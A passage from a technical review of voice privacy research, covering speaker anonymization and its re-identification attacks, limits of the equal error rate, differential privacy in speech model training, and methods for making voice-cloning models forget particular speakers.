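Choosing the replacement voice without reference to the source closes this gap, but the designer still has to decide whether everyone should get the same voice. In *Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that giving everyone the same voice makes one person's recordings easier to link than using many voices does. With a single replacement voice, the main remaining difference between the outputs is whatever is left of the source speakers, so one person's recordings cluster together. Lee and colleagues compare this to light from one lamp passing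 through a pinhole and landing on one spot. Using many replacement voices adds variation that scatters each person's recordings.

| System | Attacker's reference recordings | EER, one shared voice | EER, different voice each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5 | Anonymized | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| B5 with embeddings | Anonymized | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| B5 | Unaltered | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| B5 with embeddings | Unaltered | 48.5% | 48.7% |

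The effect is real but small, about two points. For some groups of recordings, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is as low as 0.15 points. Lee's team used the 2024 attacker, which may handle varied replacement voices badly, so the difference could be even smaller with a better attacker.

### Better attackers on the same recordings

In the First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, teams competed to break a fixed set of anonymizers. The organizers chose baselines B3, B4 and B5 and four 2024 entries with EERs between 40.36% and 42.75%. According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024), attackers received the original and anonymized reference recordings, both versions of the training data, a description of each system, and its software where available. Eleven teams made 55 submissions.

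The team that did best against six of the seven anonymizers started with a speaker recognizer already well trained on ordinary voices, whereas the 2024 challenge trained its attacker from scratch. The team adapted the recognizer to each anonymizer's output with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Another team did best against Johns Hopkins University's random mix. The team trained its speaker encoder on a mixture of datasets and its scoring step, PLDA, on anonymized speech. PLDA models how much one person's embeddings vary and how much different people's embeddings differ. The team also hid random stretches of time and frequency during training so that the encoder couldn't depend on any one cue.

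Using more data from other anonymizers didn't necessarily help. *VoxATtack* (2025), a later attack that combines the audio with the words, reports that one entry fine-tuned a single recognizer on the output of every anonymizer at once and that this was ineffective.

The best attackers lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, a reduction of 25% to 44% from the standard attacker's figures. The four entries that had reached the 40% category fell to the 20% category, and the ranking of the systems changed. The organizers' 2026 article says in its conclusion that the EERs fell below 20%, but its discussion section and the challenge results contradict this. The best anonymizers still had EERs above 25%, so even the best attacker misjudged more than one pair in four.

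### Recognizing speakers by their books

One Attacker Challenge entry was trained only on text. The organizers said it broke the rules because its team had not declared a language model it used. Still, a text-only attack on a voice anonymizer should work only if the words reveal who is speaking.

In LibriSpeech, the words alone can help identify the speaker. The recordings come from audiobooks, and different people usually read different books. The attacker's reference recordings of a reader often come from the same book as the anonymized ones, so they share its vocabulary and subject. Franzreb and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that transcribes speech and then synthesizes new speech from the text. Only the words are preserved, so the equal error rate (EER) should be about 50% if they don't identify the speaker. They report an EER of 48.2% with the speaker recognizer from the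 2024 challenge and 34.8% with one that had twice as many channels in its layers.

| Information available to the recognizer | LibriSpeech, EER after transcription | EdAcc, EER after transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Full sound of the synthetic speech | 34.8% | 45.9% |
| Speech sounds and their lengths | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Speech sounds only | 32.3% | 48.5% |

The order of the speech sounds alone can explain almost all of the identification on LibriSpeech. The risk varied greatly between readers. The easiest to identify, with an EER of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, a book from 1899. Readers with a more unusual mix of speech sounds tended to be easier to identify, with a correlation of 0.59.

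With a strong attacker, an EER of about 35% may be the best that any voice anonymizer can achieve on LibriSpeech. A system that scores 34% could be hiding the voice completely, or it could be leaking parts of the voice that add little to what the words already reveal about the speaker. Chandra's team left the words out of its analysis, partly because an audiobook reflects the author's language more than the reader's. On this benchmark, though, the words can help identify a reader no matter who wrote them, as long as each reader has their own book.

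The vocabulary problem may also explain why the transcription baseline BM3 protected English speakers much less than French, Spanish and German speakers in the 2026 multilingual track. The recordings in those three languages were also audiobooks, so this explanation works only if their books were harder to tell apart by vocabulary.

EdAcc is a better test because people in conversation don't recite a distinctive text. Even there, word choice carries some information about the speaker. Speakers with Irish, American or Jamaican accents were somewhat easier to tell apart from everyone else (EERs of about 42%) than from others with the same accent (EERs above 47%), presumably because each group shares some vocabulary. A voice anonymizer can't remove these cues, or a patient's name spoken in the middle of a sentence.

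### When the attacker learns the wrong voices

The book problem makes an anonymizer look worse than it is. The rule for choosing target voices can make one look much better.

A clinic might want anonymized patients to keep a voice of the same gender, because this helps a doctor follow the conversation. This rule reveals the patient's gender to the attacker, which should make the attack easier. But when Franzreb and colleagues applied it to private kNN-VC in 2025, the 2024 attacker's EER rose to nearly 50%, the level that would mean perfect privacy. On the same test recordings, a larger recognizer had EERs of 22.4% for the stronger privacy setting and 17.0% for the milder one.

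The smaller recognizer seems to have learned to identify target voices instead of source speakers. The attacker has to train it to group recordings by source, but the target voice is much easier to recognize, with a success rate of 96% compared with 10% for the source. Learning the targets does not help a recognizer identify new sources.

To correct this, Franzreb's team added a classifier that predicts the target from the recognizer's embedding. Training would normally adjust the recognizer to help this classifier, but they reversed the sign of the adjustment, so the recognizer learned to discard information that revealed the target. They began this only after six of the ten passes through the data, because the classifier's early signals are mostly noise.

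| Anonymizer, same-gender targets | EER, larger recognizer | EER, after removing target information |
|---|---|---|
| B5 | 17.4% | 13.9% |
| Private kNN-VC, strong setting | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Private kNN-VC, mild setting | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| Original kNN-VC | 5.2% | 5.0% |

With random targets, removing the target information made no consistent difference. The correction is therefore most useful for systems that restrict the choice of target, and using a large enough recognizer matters more. The same weakness in small recognizers might explain part of the pinhole effect, since varied replacement voices interfere with them more, but nobody appears to have tested this.

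### What the EER hides about individuals

Suppose an anonymizer hides nine people in ten perfectly and leaves the tenth completely recognizable. The attacker guesses for the nine and always matches the tenth. The EER is about 47%, which looks close to perfect. A different anonymizer could have the same EER because it gives everyone slightly imperfect protection. If the attacker accepts only pairs that score above nearly all false matches, so that 1% of different-speaker pairs get through, it finds about 11% of the true matches with the first anonymizer and 1.4% with the second. (The calculation assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.)

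*VoxGuard* (2025) applies this idea from membership inference to anonymization. It finds that attacks with similar EERs can differ greatly at low false positive rates. Simple attacks also recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymized speech, a leak that an identity EER doesn't measure.

Similarity rank disclosure, the measure that Chandra's team used, asks how high the true speaker ranks among a set of candidates. With N candidates, if the true speaker lands at a given rank with probability p, seeing that rank discloses:

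disclosure in bits = log₂(N × p)

If the attacker is guessing, p is 1/N and the disclosure is zero. With 40 candidates, certainty would be worth log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. Chandra and colleagues applied this to the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge, with encoders trained on each system's output:

| System | EER | True speaker ranked first of 40 | Largest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 4.6% | 56.6% | 4.50 bits |
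| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 2.35 bits |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% | 2.30 bits |
| B5 with smoothed pitch | 33.2% | 5.4% | 1.32 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 1.60 bits |
| Emotion-matched voices | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.96 bits |
| Neural codec | 40.8% | 69.4% | 4.79 bits |
| Random mix | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.88 bits |

The neural codec system and the random mix have almost identical EERs, but the attacker picked out the right speaker 69.4% of the time for the codec system and 4.6% for the mix. The likely cause is that the codec team apparently gave all of a person's recordings the same treatment, instead of a new voice each time. Chandra's team suspects that the reference recordings kept the speaker's own voice, so the standard test compared anonymized speech with speech that was effectively unprotected. The new measure revealed this partly because Chandra's team pooled the two kinds of recordings before comparing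 them, so an EER on the pooled recordings might have revealed it too.

Even the "largest disclosure" is the largest value over ranks, averaged across speakers, so it doesn't measure the risk to the most exposed person. For nearly every system, it follows directly from the share ranked first. Error rates for each speaker, like those Franzreb's team computed for the audiobook readers, come closer to measuring an individual's risk.

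A 2025 framework validated by the French data protection authority builds on European guidance about when data count as anonymous. It measures linkability, the chance that an attacker can correctly connect an anonymized recording to the original speaker, for example by matching a patient's disguised message to the patient's podcast. It also measures singling out, the chance that an attacker can isolate one individual in the anonymized data without necessarily knowing who it is, for example by telling that 12 of a hospital's messages come from one unknown person. Across attack scenarios, the EER stayed about the same while both measures changed much more. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude from such results that EERs understate the remaining risk.

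### Why the EER is still useful

The EER needs relatively little data, which matters because the 2024 English test had only 40 speakers. That is too few to reliably measure a false positive rate of 0.1% across people, just as 25 non-members were too few in the membership tests. The EER is also a single number that researchers have reported since 2020, and it mostly agrees with the newer identification rate. Apart from the neural codec system, the two measures rank the systems in the table in the same order, except that B5 and its pitch-smoothing variant swap places.

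Most of the errors in this section came from weak attackers or badly prepared data, which would distort other measures too, as Chandra and colleagues note about their own. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's side of the test can change the result. The defense adds faint noise to reference recordings that an attacker might collect, such as clips on social media, so that the anonymizer produces garbled speech when the attacker runs those clips through it. Against the 2026 attacker, this raised B4's EER from 14.3% to 44.5%, although the anonymized recordings that the user shared did not change.

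This protects a user who controls every clip of their voice. But a patient with an old podcast online would be as easy to identify as before, because the attacker could use the podcast instead. An EER therefore applies to a particular combination of anonymizer, attacker and reference recordings, and it can overstate the protection against an attacker with better recordings.

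## Training with anonymized speech or with differential privacy

A developer can anonymize a whole training set so that the text-to-speech model never receives the real voices of the people in it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the original recordings and train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can change the model. Anonymization works with any model, but nobody seems to have measured how well it protects the people whose recordings were used in training. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee usually covers a single recording, not a person who contributed hundreds.

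### Text-to-speech trained on altered voices

In *Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Training with Speaker Anonymized Data*, Huang, Wu and Toda (2024) ran the first experiment of this kind. They anonymized the VCTK speech dataset in five ways and trained the text-to-speech model VITS on each version. They had each trained model imitate 11 people who were not in the training data. Listeners rated the output for naturalness from 1 to 5 and for likeness to the real person from 1 to 4.

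Two of the methods only process the signal. One raises or lowers the pitch by three to five semitones, and the other, VoicePrivacy baseline B2, changes the timbre. The remaining three use neural networks. B1b, a variant of B1, averages 100 voices from a pool. The GAN method reduces speech to a phonetic transcription and gives it an artificial voice, much as B3 does. The neural codec method re-creates the speech to match a random sample of another person's speech.

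| Training data | Attacker's EER | Change in voice variety | Naturalness of the model | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VCTK | – | – | 3.82 | 2.59 |
| Pitch shift | 4.94% | −0.66 | 3.13 | 2.41 |
| B2 | 5.91% | −2.53 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| B1b | 9.28% | −8.85 | 3.04 | 1.61 |
| GAN | 39.67% | −3.70 | 3.42 | 1.85 |
| Neural codec | 45.77% | −2.40 | 2.53 | 2.02 |

The third column gives the gain of voice distinctiveness, a VoicePrivacy measure. It is zero when the anonymized voices differ from each other as much as the originals did, and negative when they sound more alike.

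All five methods made the model worse. Pitch shifting reduced likeness the least, but its EER of 4.94% means the attacker still recognized nearly everyone. The two methods with an EER near 50% reduced likeness from 2.59 to about 2. A zero-shot model has to learn from its training data how voices differ, so it performs worse when the anonymizer makes everyone sound similar. An anonymizer that gave everyone the same voice could have an EER near 50% and still produce a useless training set.

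The attacker's EER hardly predicted the trained model's naturalness (correlation 0.23) or likeness (−0.06). The word error rate predicted naturalness (−0.79) better than likeness (−0.53). The best automatic predictor of naturalness was UTMOS (0.87), software that estimates listeners' ratings, and the best predictor of likeness was voice distinctiveness (0.83). These results are tentative because, with only five methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

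### Anonymized collections that others can train on

Some researchers anonymize speech collections so they can share them. VoxCeleb2, a standard collection for training speaker verification, is no longer available from its official website. *SYNVOX2* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an anonymized substitute with the same 5,994 speakers. Their method rotates each speaker embedding to a new position, and they trained it to make the new voices distinct from the originals and from each other.

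A standard verification model had an equal error rate (EER) of 28% to 35% when it compared original recordings with anonymized ones, up from 2% when it compared originals with each other. But models trained on the anonymized recordings had EERs of 7.4% to 11.4% on real speech, compared with 1.3% for a model trained on the originals. The anonymized recordings were more useful for training when the method computed a new voice for each recording instead of one per person, because this kept more of the natural variation in each person's speech.

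In September 2026, *VoxTubeS* (Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi, 2026) released seven anonymized versions of 1.29 million English recordings of 1,511 people, taken from YouTube videos. The two OHNN versions use the rotation method from SynVox2, and one of them adds a training objective (SC) that makes the waveform generator keep the new voice consistent. The two SALT versions blend the features of four or eight LibriSpeech speakers. The three DAIEN versions synthesize the speech from a transcript and use the original speaker's clip as a reference with a negative weight, which pushes the output away from that person's voice.

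| Training data | EER, one recording | Linked to the right person among 1,000, using 30 recordings | EER of a verifier trained on it | Voice variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49% | 100% | 4.75% | 97.3 |
| OHNN-HiFiGAN | 32.70% | 5.4% | 12.32% | 27.0 |
| OHNN-BigVGAN-SC | 38.02% | 2.5% | 12.40% | 36.3 |
| SALT, four voices | 26.84% | 17.5% | 8.86% | 16.5 |
| SALT, eight voices | 26.08% | 13.8% | 9.56% | 14.2 |
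| DAIEN, weight −0.5 | 33.39% | 14.3% | 14.05% | 8.0 |
| DAIEN, weight −0.75 | 39.97% | 3.8% | 23.70% | 4.8 |
| DAIEN, weight −1.0 | 44.28% | 1.0% | 44.71% | 2.9 |

Voice variety here is roughly the number of independent ways the speakers' embeddings differ. The strongest DAIEN setting hides speakers' identities best, but a verifier trained on its output is barely better than guessing. That setting moved 1,504 of the 1,511 voices into a region of mostly male voices.

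Both studies probably overstate privacy, because they used the ignorant attacker, the weakest kind in the VoicePrivacy challenges. They measured usefulness for speaker verification, so their results don't show how well a text-to-speech model would do with the same data.

### From the altered recordings to the trained model

The EERs above measure how well an attacker can identify speakers from the altered recordings. A user of a text-to-speech model trained on those recordings has only the model. The model can't learn more about a person from the recordings than they contain, so perfectly anonymized data would be safe. But an EER measures how well one attacker does, usually with one recording at a time, while the model trains on all of a person's recordings together.

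An attacker can combine faint traces of a speaker across many recordings. With 30 recordings per person, the attacker linked 17.5% of the people in the four-voice SALT version to the right one of 1,000 candidates, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Some of this may come from background sound, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept. A text-to-speech model might pick up the same traces or average them away.

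Evidence from image classifiers suggests that private data can still leak when a model is trained on artificial stand-ins for it. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) tested whether such classifiers revealed which private images their stand-ins came from. One way to make stand-ins is dataset distillation, which optimizes a small set of artificial images until they train a classifier almost as well as the full collection. With one such method, when the artificial images started as private ones, the test identified 18% of the most exposed private images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they started as random noise, it identified 0.24%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. For three other methods that started from private images, the test identified between 1.3% and 17.7%.

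Anonymized speech resembles the stand-in images that started out as private ones, because each altered recording begins as a real one and keeps its words and often its timing. The comparison is loose, since the image models were classifiers and the figures are for deliberately mislabeled images, which models memorize unusually well. Zhao and Zhang also found stand-in images that looked almost identical to private ones even though the membership test on the classifier mostly failed. A developer who plans to share the altered data therefore has to check both the data and the model.

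Nobody seems to have published a membership test on a speech synthesis model trained on anonymized recordings. Huang and colleagues didn't test their models this way, and they measured the equal error rates on LibriSpeech, not on the VCTK recordings they trained the models on. In 2019, Miao and colleagues left the same question about speech recognizers to future research.

A fairly simple experiment would be to fine-tune a model on anonymized recordings of half the speakers in a collection, then run the recitation test on all the speakers. The test should use both the original clips and clips put through the same anonymizer, because a model trained on altered voices might react only to those. My guess is that anonymization hides speakers better than it hides recordings. Cai and colleagues found that information about individual recordings leaks mostly through the part of the model that may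 learn rhythm and melody, and many anonymizers leave rhythm and melody in place.

Replacing speakers' voices with a real donor's voice also carries a risk, because a model trained on that speech learns the donor's voice, and the donor effectively becomes a training speaker. Huang and colleagues assume that the data behind the anonymizer needs no protection because it is public and its use is authorized. The donors' consent therefore matters as much as the anonymizer's score.

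### A formal guarantee for the altered speech

Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, replaced the EER with a guarantee that holds against every attacker. For any two possible speakers A and B and any set of outputs:

probability of the output if A spoke ≤ e^ε × probability of the output if B spoke

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the output is equally likely whoever spoke. At ε = 1, seeing the output can change the odds between two candidate speakers by a factor of at most about 2.7.

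Their system transcribes a recording and has the zero-shot model Qwen3-TTS read the transcript using an altered speaker embedding. They tried two ways of altering the embedding. One was adding random noise, which raised the attacker's EER to its highest level only when ε was about 2,600 or less. An ε of 2,600 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, because e^2600 is so large. They suspect the apparent privacy came from the synthesizer breaking down and producing generic speech.

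The better method replaces the embedding with that of one of 527 public donors, choosing each donor with probability proportional to exp(ε × similarity / 4), where similarity is the cosine similarity between the donor and the real speaker. At ε = 1, no donor can be more than 1.65 times as likely as another. The EER stayed at the level of guessing for every ε up to about 100, so the method works even when ε is small enough to give a strong guarantee. This is expected, because picking a donor uniformly at random has an ε of zero. Raising ε only makes the chosen donor more likely to resemble the original speaker.

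No further processing of the output, including training a model on it, can weaken the guarantee. This would close the gap described in the previous section for the voice, but the guarantee doesn't cover the words. Tsaprazlis and colleagues didn't train a model on the altered speech or test an attacker trained on it.

The guarantee also depends on how often the system draws a donor. If it draws one for each recording, the ε values add up, so a speaker with 200 recordings at ε = 1 has a total ε of 200. Reusing one donor for all of a speaker's recordings keeps the total at 1, but the system has to know which recordings belong to the same person. The donors get no protection, since their real voices appear in the output.

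### How DP-SGD limits what a model learns

Differential privacy can also apply to training on the original recordings. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the parameters so that the error falls. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B training examples.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
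3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a length of C if it is longer. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every parameter's total, with a standard deviation of σ × C. Divide by B and update the parameters.
5. Work out ε for the whole training run from σ, the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of updates.

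Clipping ensures that one example can move the total by at most C, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to detect. If D is the training set and D′ is the same set with one example added or removed, then for any set S of possible models:

probability that training on D gives a model in S ≤ e^ε × probability that training on D′ does + δ

The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures. The inequality also limits the share of members that any membership test can find to e^ε times the test's false positive rate, plus δ. At a 1% false positive rate, a test could find at most about 2.7% of members if ε is 1, and 55% if ε is 4. If ε is 10, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

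### A guarantee per recording is weaker for a person

In text-to-speech, an example is normally one recording. Removing a person means removing all their recordings, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, describe this rule, called group privacy. A person with k recordings has a guarantee with

ε for the person = k × ε

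δ for the person = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table shows what this means for a test with a 1% false positive rate, leaving out δ:

| Recordings by one person | ε = 0.02 per recording | Most members a test could find | ε = 4 per recording | Most members a test could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 4 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 40 | no useful limit |
| 50 | 1 | 2.7% | 200 | no useful limit |
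| 200 | 4 | 55% | 800 | no useful limit |

Someone with 200 recordings, probably about as many as each member had in the VCTK experiments, therefore needs an ε of 0.02 per recording to get an ε of 4 for all of them together. The δ per recording also has to be about 2,650 times smaller than the δ for the whole person. These figures are pessimistic, since tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, as Chua and colleagues note. But a person with more recordings still gets a weaker guarantee.

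The alternative is to make the person the unit of privacy. In user-wise DP-SGD, the developer samples a batch of people, averages the gradients over several examples from each person, clips each person's average and adds noise. Every person then gets the same guarantee, however many recordings they contributed.

Protecting each person with differential privacy requires training data from many people. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 240,000 emails from roughly 18,000 senders and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With at most ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy and 28.5 with an ε of 8 per sender. On book summaries, where the privacy guarantee applied to each book, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.0.

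With 25 speakers, the noise added for differential privacy would have to hide one person's contribution among only 24 others, which would probably ruin the model. If the developer fine-tunes on a single person to copy their voice, a strong guarantee for that person would keep the model from learning the voice, because the model would have to turn out almost the same without their recordings. Per-speaker guarantees make more sense for the original training of a zero-shot model, which can draw on thousands of voices and doesn't need to reproduce any particular one.

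### Defences on a fine-tuned voice model

Cai and colleagues tried DP-SGD and three less demanding defences against their own membership tests, using CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK. The three were stopping the fine-tuning early, adding noise to the user's reference clip, and shortening it.

| Defence | Speaker-level AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Record-level AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
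|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| Early stopping | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
| Barely audible noise (40 dB) | 0.970 | 81.4% | 0.838 | 15.7% |
| Clearly audible noise (25 dB) | 0.923 | 55.9% | 0.808 | 12.6% |
| First half of the clip only | 0.878 | 49.0% | 0.746 | 10.0% |
| First fifth of the clip only | 0.695 | 2.4% | 0.657 | 6.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
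| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |

Early stopping protects recordings much better than it protects speakers, because the model learns voices early in fine-tuning. Doubling the usual number of steps raised the speaker-level AUC only from 0.980 to 0.984, while the record-level AUC continued to rise.

Adding noise to the user's clip or shortening it changes only the model's input, so everything the model learned about the training speakers stays in its parameters. Cutting the clip to a fifth of its length weakened the tests a lot, but it would also make the product worse at imitating anyone. A tester might get around the shortening by sending a much longer clip.

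DP-SGD brought both tests close to guessing, which is better than the formal guarantee requires, since an ε of 10 allows a nearly perfect test even for a single recording. The guarantee covers the worst case, and these tests may be far from the best possible attack. The paper gives no value for δ and doesn't specify whether ε applies to recordings or speakers, but it probably applies to recordings because standard DP-SGD protects single examples. In that case, speakers have little or no formal guarantee, and the low speaker-level AUC is an experimental finding about one model and one dataset.

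How much differential privacy reduces speech quality here is unknown. Cai and colleagues write that its guarantees typically come with a "non-trivial" loss of quality, but their appendix on DP-SGD gives only the results of the membership tests. Those tests would also give an AUC of about 0.5 for a model that had learned nothing from the fine-tuning. At the speaker level, such a result means that fine-tuning gave members almost no extra likeness, so a developer who fine-tuned to get a better likeness would have lost that benefit along with the leak. The fine-tuning could still have helped with features that the speakers share, such as British accents, but checking this would take listening tests or similarity scores from before and after private fine-tuning.

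A large speech recognition model can still work well after fine-tuning with DP-SGD. *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models* (2024) describes a recognizer with over 600 million parameters, fine-tuned with an ε of 10 and a δ of 0.0000035. Its word error rates were 4.6% on the clean LibriSpeech test and 8.1% on the harder one. Its developers updated only a small share of the parameters, which helps because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. This result may not carry over to voice cloning, because hiding individual voices does little harm to a recognizer but removes what a voice-cloning model has to reproduce.

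## Removing a speaker from a trained model

Developers have to set up anonymization or differential privacy before they train a model. Once the model is finished, a narrator whose recordings went into it can only ask for removal, which European data protection law allows people to do with their personal data. Retraining a zero-shot model without the narrator's recordings barely affects how well it can copy their voice.

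In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox once with ten particular speakers in the data and once without them, then gave both models clips of those ten people. The average similarity between clip and output was 0.708 for the first model and 0.687 for the second. Two real recordings of one person average 0.66 with the same encoder. The second model could still imitate the ten speakers because zero-shot models can imitate voices that were not in their training data.

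### Two meanings of removal

A person who asks for removal might want the developer to undo the influence of their recordings. The standard for this is a model retrained without those recordings, and the aim is to match its behavior with less computation than retraining. Or the person might want the model to stop imitating their voice but still be able to imitate others.

Speech recognition illustrates the first aim. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a recognizer on 100 VCTK speakers, then made it forget five of them. The tests used recordings of those five that the recognizer had not trained on. A membership classifier scored 60.1% on the original model, 52.7% on a model retrained without the five, and 52.6% after the paper's removal method, where 50% is guessing. The recognizer still had to transcribe the five people's speech as well as it would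 a stranger's. Its word error rate on their speech was 8.90% before the removal and 9.55% after, compared with 11.05% for the retrained model. Reversing the training on the five people's recordings, a common approach to unlearning, raised the word error rate to 99.61%.

By this standard, a voice-cloning model that has properly forgotten a narrator would still imitate the narrator well. To prevent this, the model would have to process the narrator's voice differently from a stranger's.

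### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Kim's team proposed a method called Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU). It relies on VoiceBox's ability to speak without a reference clip, in a voice that changes with the random starting noise:

1. Make two copies of the original model. Freeze one, the teacher, and train the other, the student.
2. Take a recording of a person to forget, along with its transcript. Give the teacher only the transcript, so that it reads the words in a random voice.
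3. Give the student the transcript and part of the person's recording, and train it to produce the teacher's speech instead of the person's.
4. For everyone else, train the student on real recordings in the usual way, so that it keeps its ability to imitate.

The quantity that training minimizes is:

total error = 0.2 × error on other people + 0.8 × error on the people to forget

The random voices are meant to keep users from recovering the person's voice. If the student always raised the person's pitch, for example, a user could lower it again.

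A simpler variant, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), needs no teacher model. It joins a clip of the speaker being forgotten with a recording of another person, hides all of the second recording and trains the model to fill it in. VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the audio on both sides, but here it has audio on only one side.

The researchers trained VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by some 7,000 people. They chose the ten speakers to remove at random from those with between 440 and 4,603 seconds of speech, the middle half of the range. Each had about 20 minutes of speech, and the researchers set aside five of those minutes for testing. Every test used a three-second clip. The main TGU run took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

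| Model | Similarity, ten forgotten people | Similarity, other people | WER, forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Trained further on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Training reversed on the ten | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushed away from the original's output for the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
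| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

TGU is the only method that suppressed the ten voices without much damage elsewhere. Its score of 0.169 is near the top of the normal range for pairs of different people, about three-quarters of which score below 0.17. Twenty-five listeners rated the likeness to the forgotten people at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44.

The scores for other people come from LibriSpeech readers who were not in the training data, so they don't show whether the model still imitates the thousands of remaining training speakers as well as before.

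TGU also worked on someone outside the training data, reducing the similarity of the model's imitations from 0.678 to 0.186. There was no data to remove, so TGU must act on the model's ability to imitate. The effect doesn't seem to spread to people who sound similar. For clips with a similarity above 0.40 to some recording of a forgotten person, TGU lowered the model's imitation score only from 0.637 to 0.622, while SGU lowered it to 0.411.

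### Measuring whether the new voices are random

A low similarity score doesn't show that the replacement voices vary, so Kim's team introduced a metric called spk-ZRF. For each test sentence, the unlearned model speaks with the person's clip and the original model speaks the same sentence without any clip. A speaker encoder turns the two outputs into embeddings a and b. The metric converts each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1 (a step called softmax) and measures how far apart they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when they are identical:

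spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSD(softmax(a), softmax(b))

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are as random as those the original model invents. For the ten forgotten people, the score rose from 0.846 before unlearning to 0.871 after TGU.

I don't think the metric shows much. The retrained model scored 0.823 on other people and the original 0.857, although the two imitated those people about equally well. That difference is larger than the one TGU made. The metric could also reward a model that always answers in the same bland voice. Suppose a voice is a single number and random voices are equally likely to be −1 or 1. Two independent random voices have an average squared difference of 2, while a fixed voice at 0 always has a squared difference of 1 from a random one, so the fixed voice looks like a better match for a random voice than another random voice does. A more direct test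 would be to generate many sentences from one person's clip and check that the voices differ. A plot of the embeddings in the paper suggests that they do, since the outputs for forgotten people don't cluster by person.

### Poisoning StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues call their version of the task Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning, because it deliberately damages one of a model's abilities. They worked with StyleTTS2, in which a diffusion module produces a list of numbers describing the voice and style. They retrained only that module, for 60,000 steps.

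In each training example, the correct answer is the style of someone the model should still imitate. Half the time, the researchers swap that person's reference clip for a clip of someone to forget and leave the correct answer unchanged. The model learns to answer a forgotten person's clip in a retained person's style. With z for the module's output and t for the correct answer:

poisoning loss = ‖z − t‖²

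In the version adapted from TGU, t comes from a frozen copy of the original module. In a new version, Encoder-Guided Poisoning (EGP), it comes directly from the retained person's recording. The researchers also tried adding a triplet loss, which applies only when the clip belongs to a forgotten person. With f for the style of a forgotten speaker:

triplet loss = max(0, ‖z − t‖² − ‖z − f‖² + 0.3)

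If the output's squared distance is 0.2 to the correct answer and 0.4 to the forgotten speaker, the loss is 0.1, so training pushes the output further from the forgotten speaker. If the distance to the correct answer stays at 0.2, the loss falls to zero once the distance to the forgotten speaker reaches 0.5.

The table covers people from the training data. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen output for a retained person is closer to its reference clip than a randomly chosen output for a forgotten person is to its own. The perfect filter always detects a forgotten person's clip and swaps it for someone else's, which shows what an ideal method could achieve. The last column is explained below.

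| People to forget | Method | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, retained | AUC | Max-FSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaltered model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | – |
| 1 | Perfect filter | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | EGP | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | – |
| 1 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | – |
| 15 | Unaltered model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 15 | Perfect filter | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
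| 15 | EGP | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 15 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 100 | Unaltered model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Perfect filter | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
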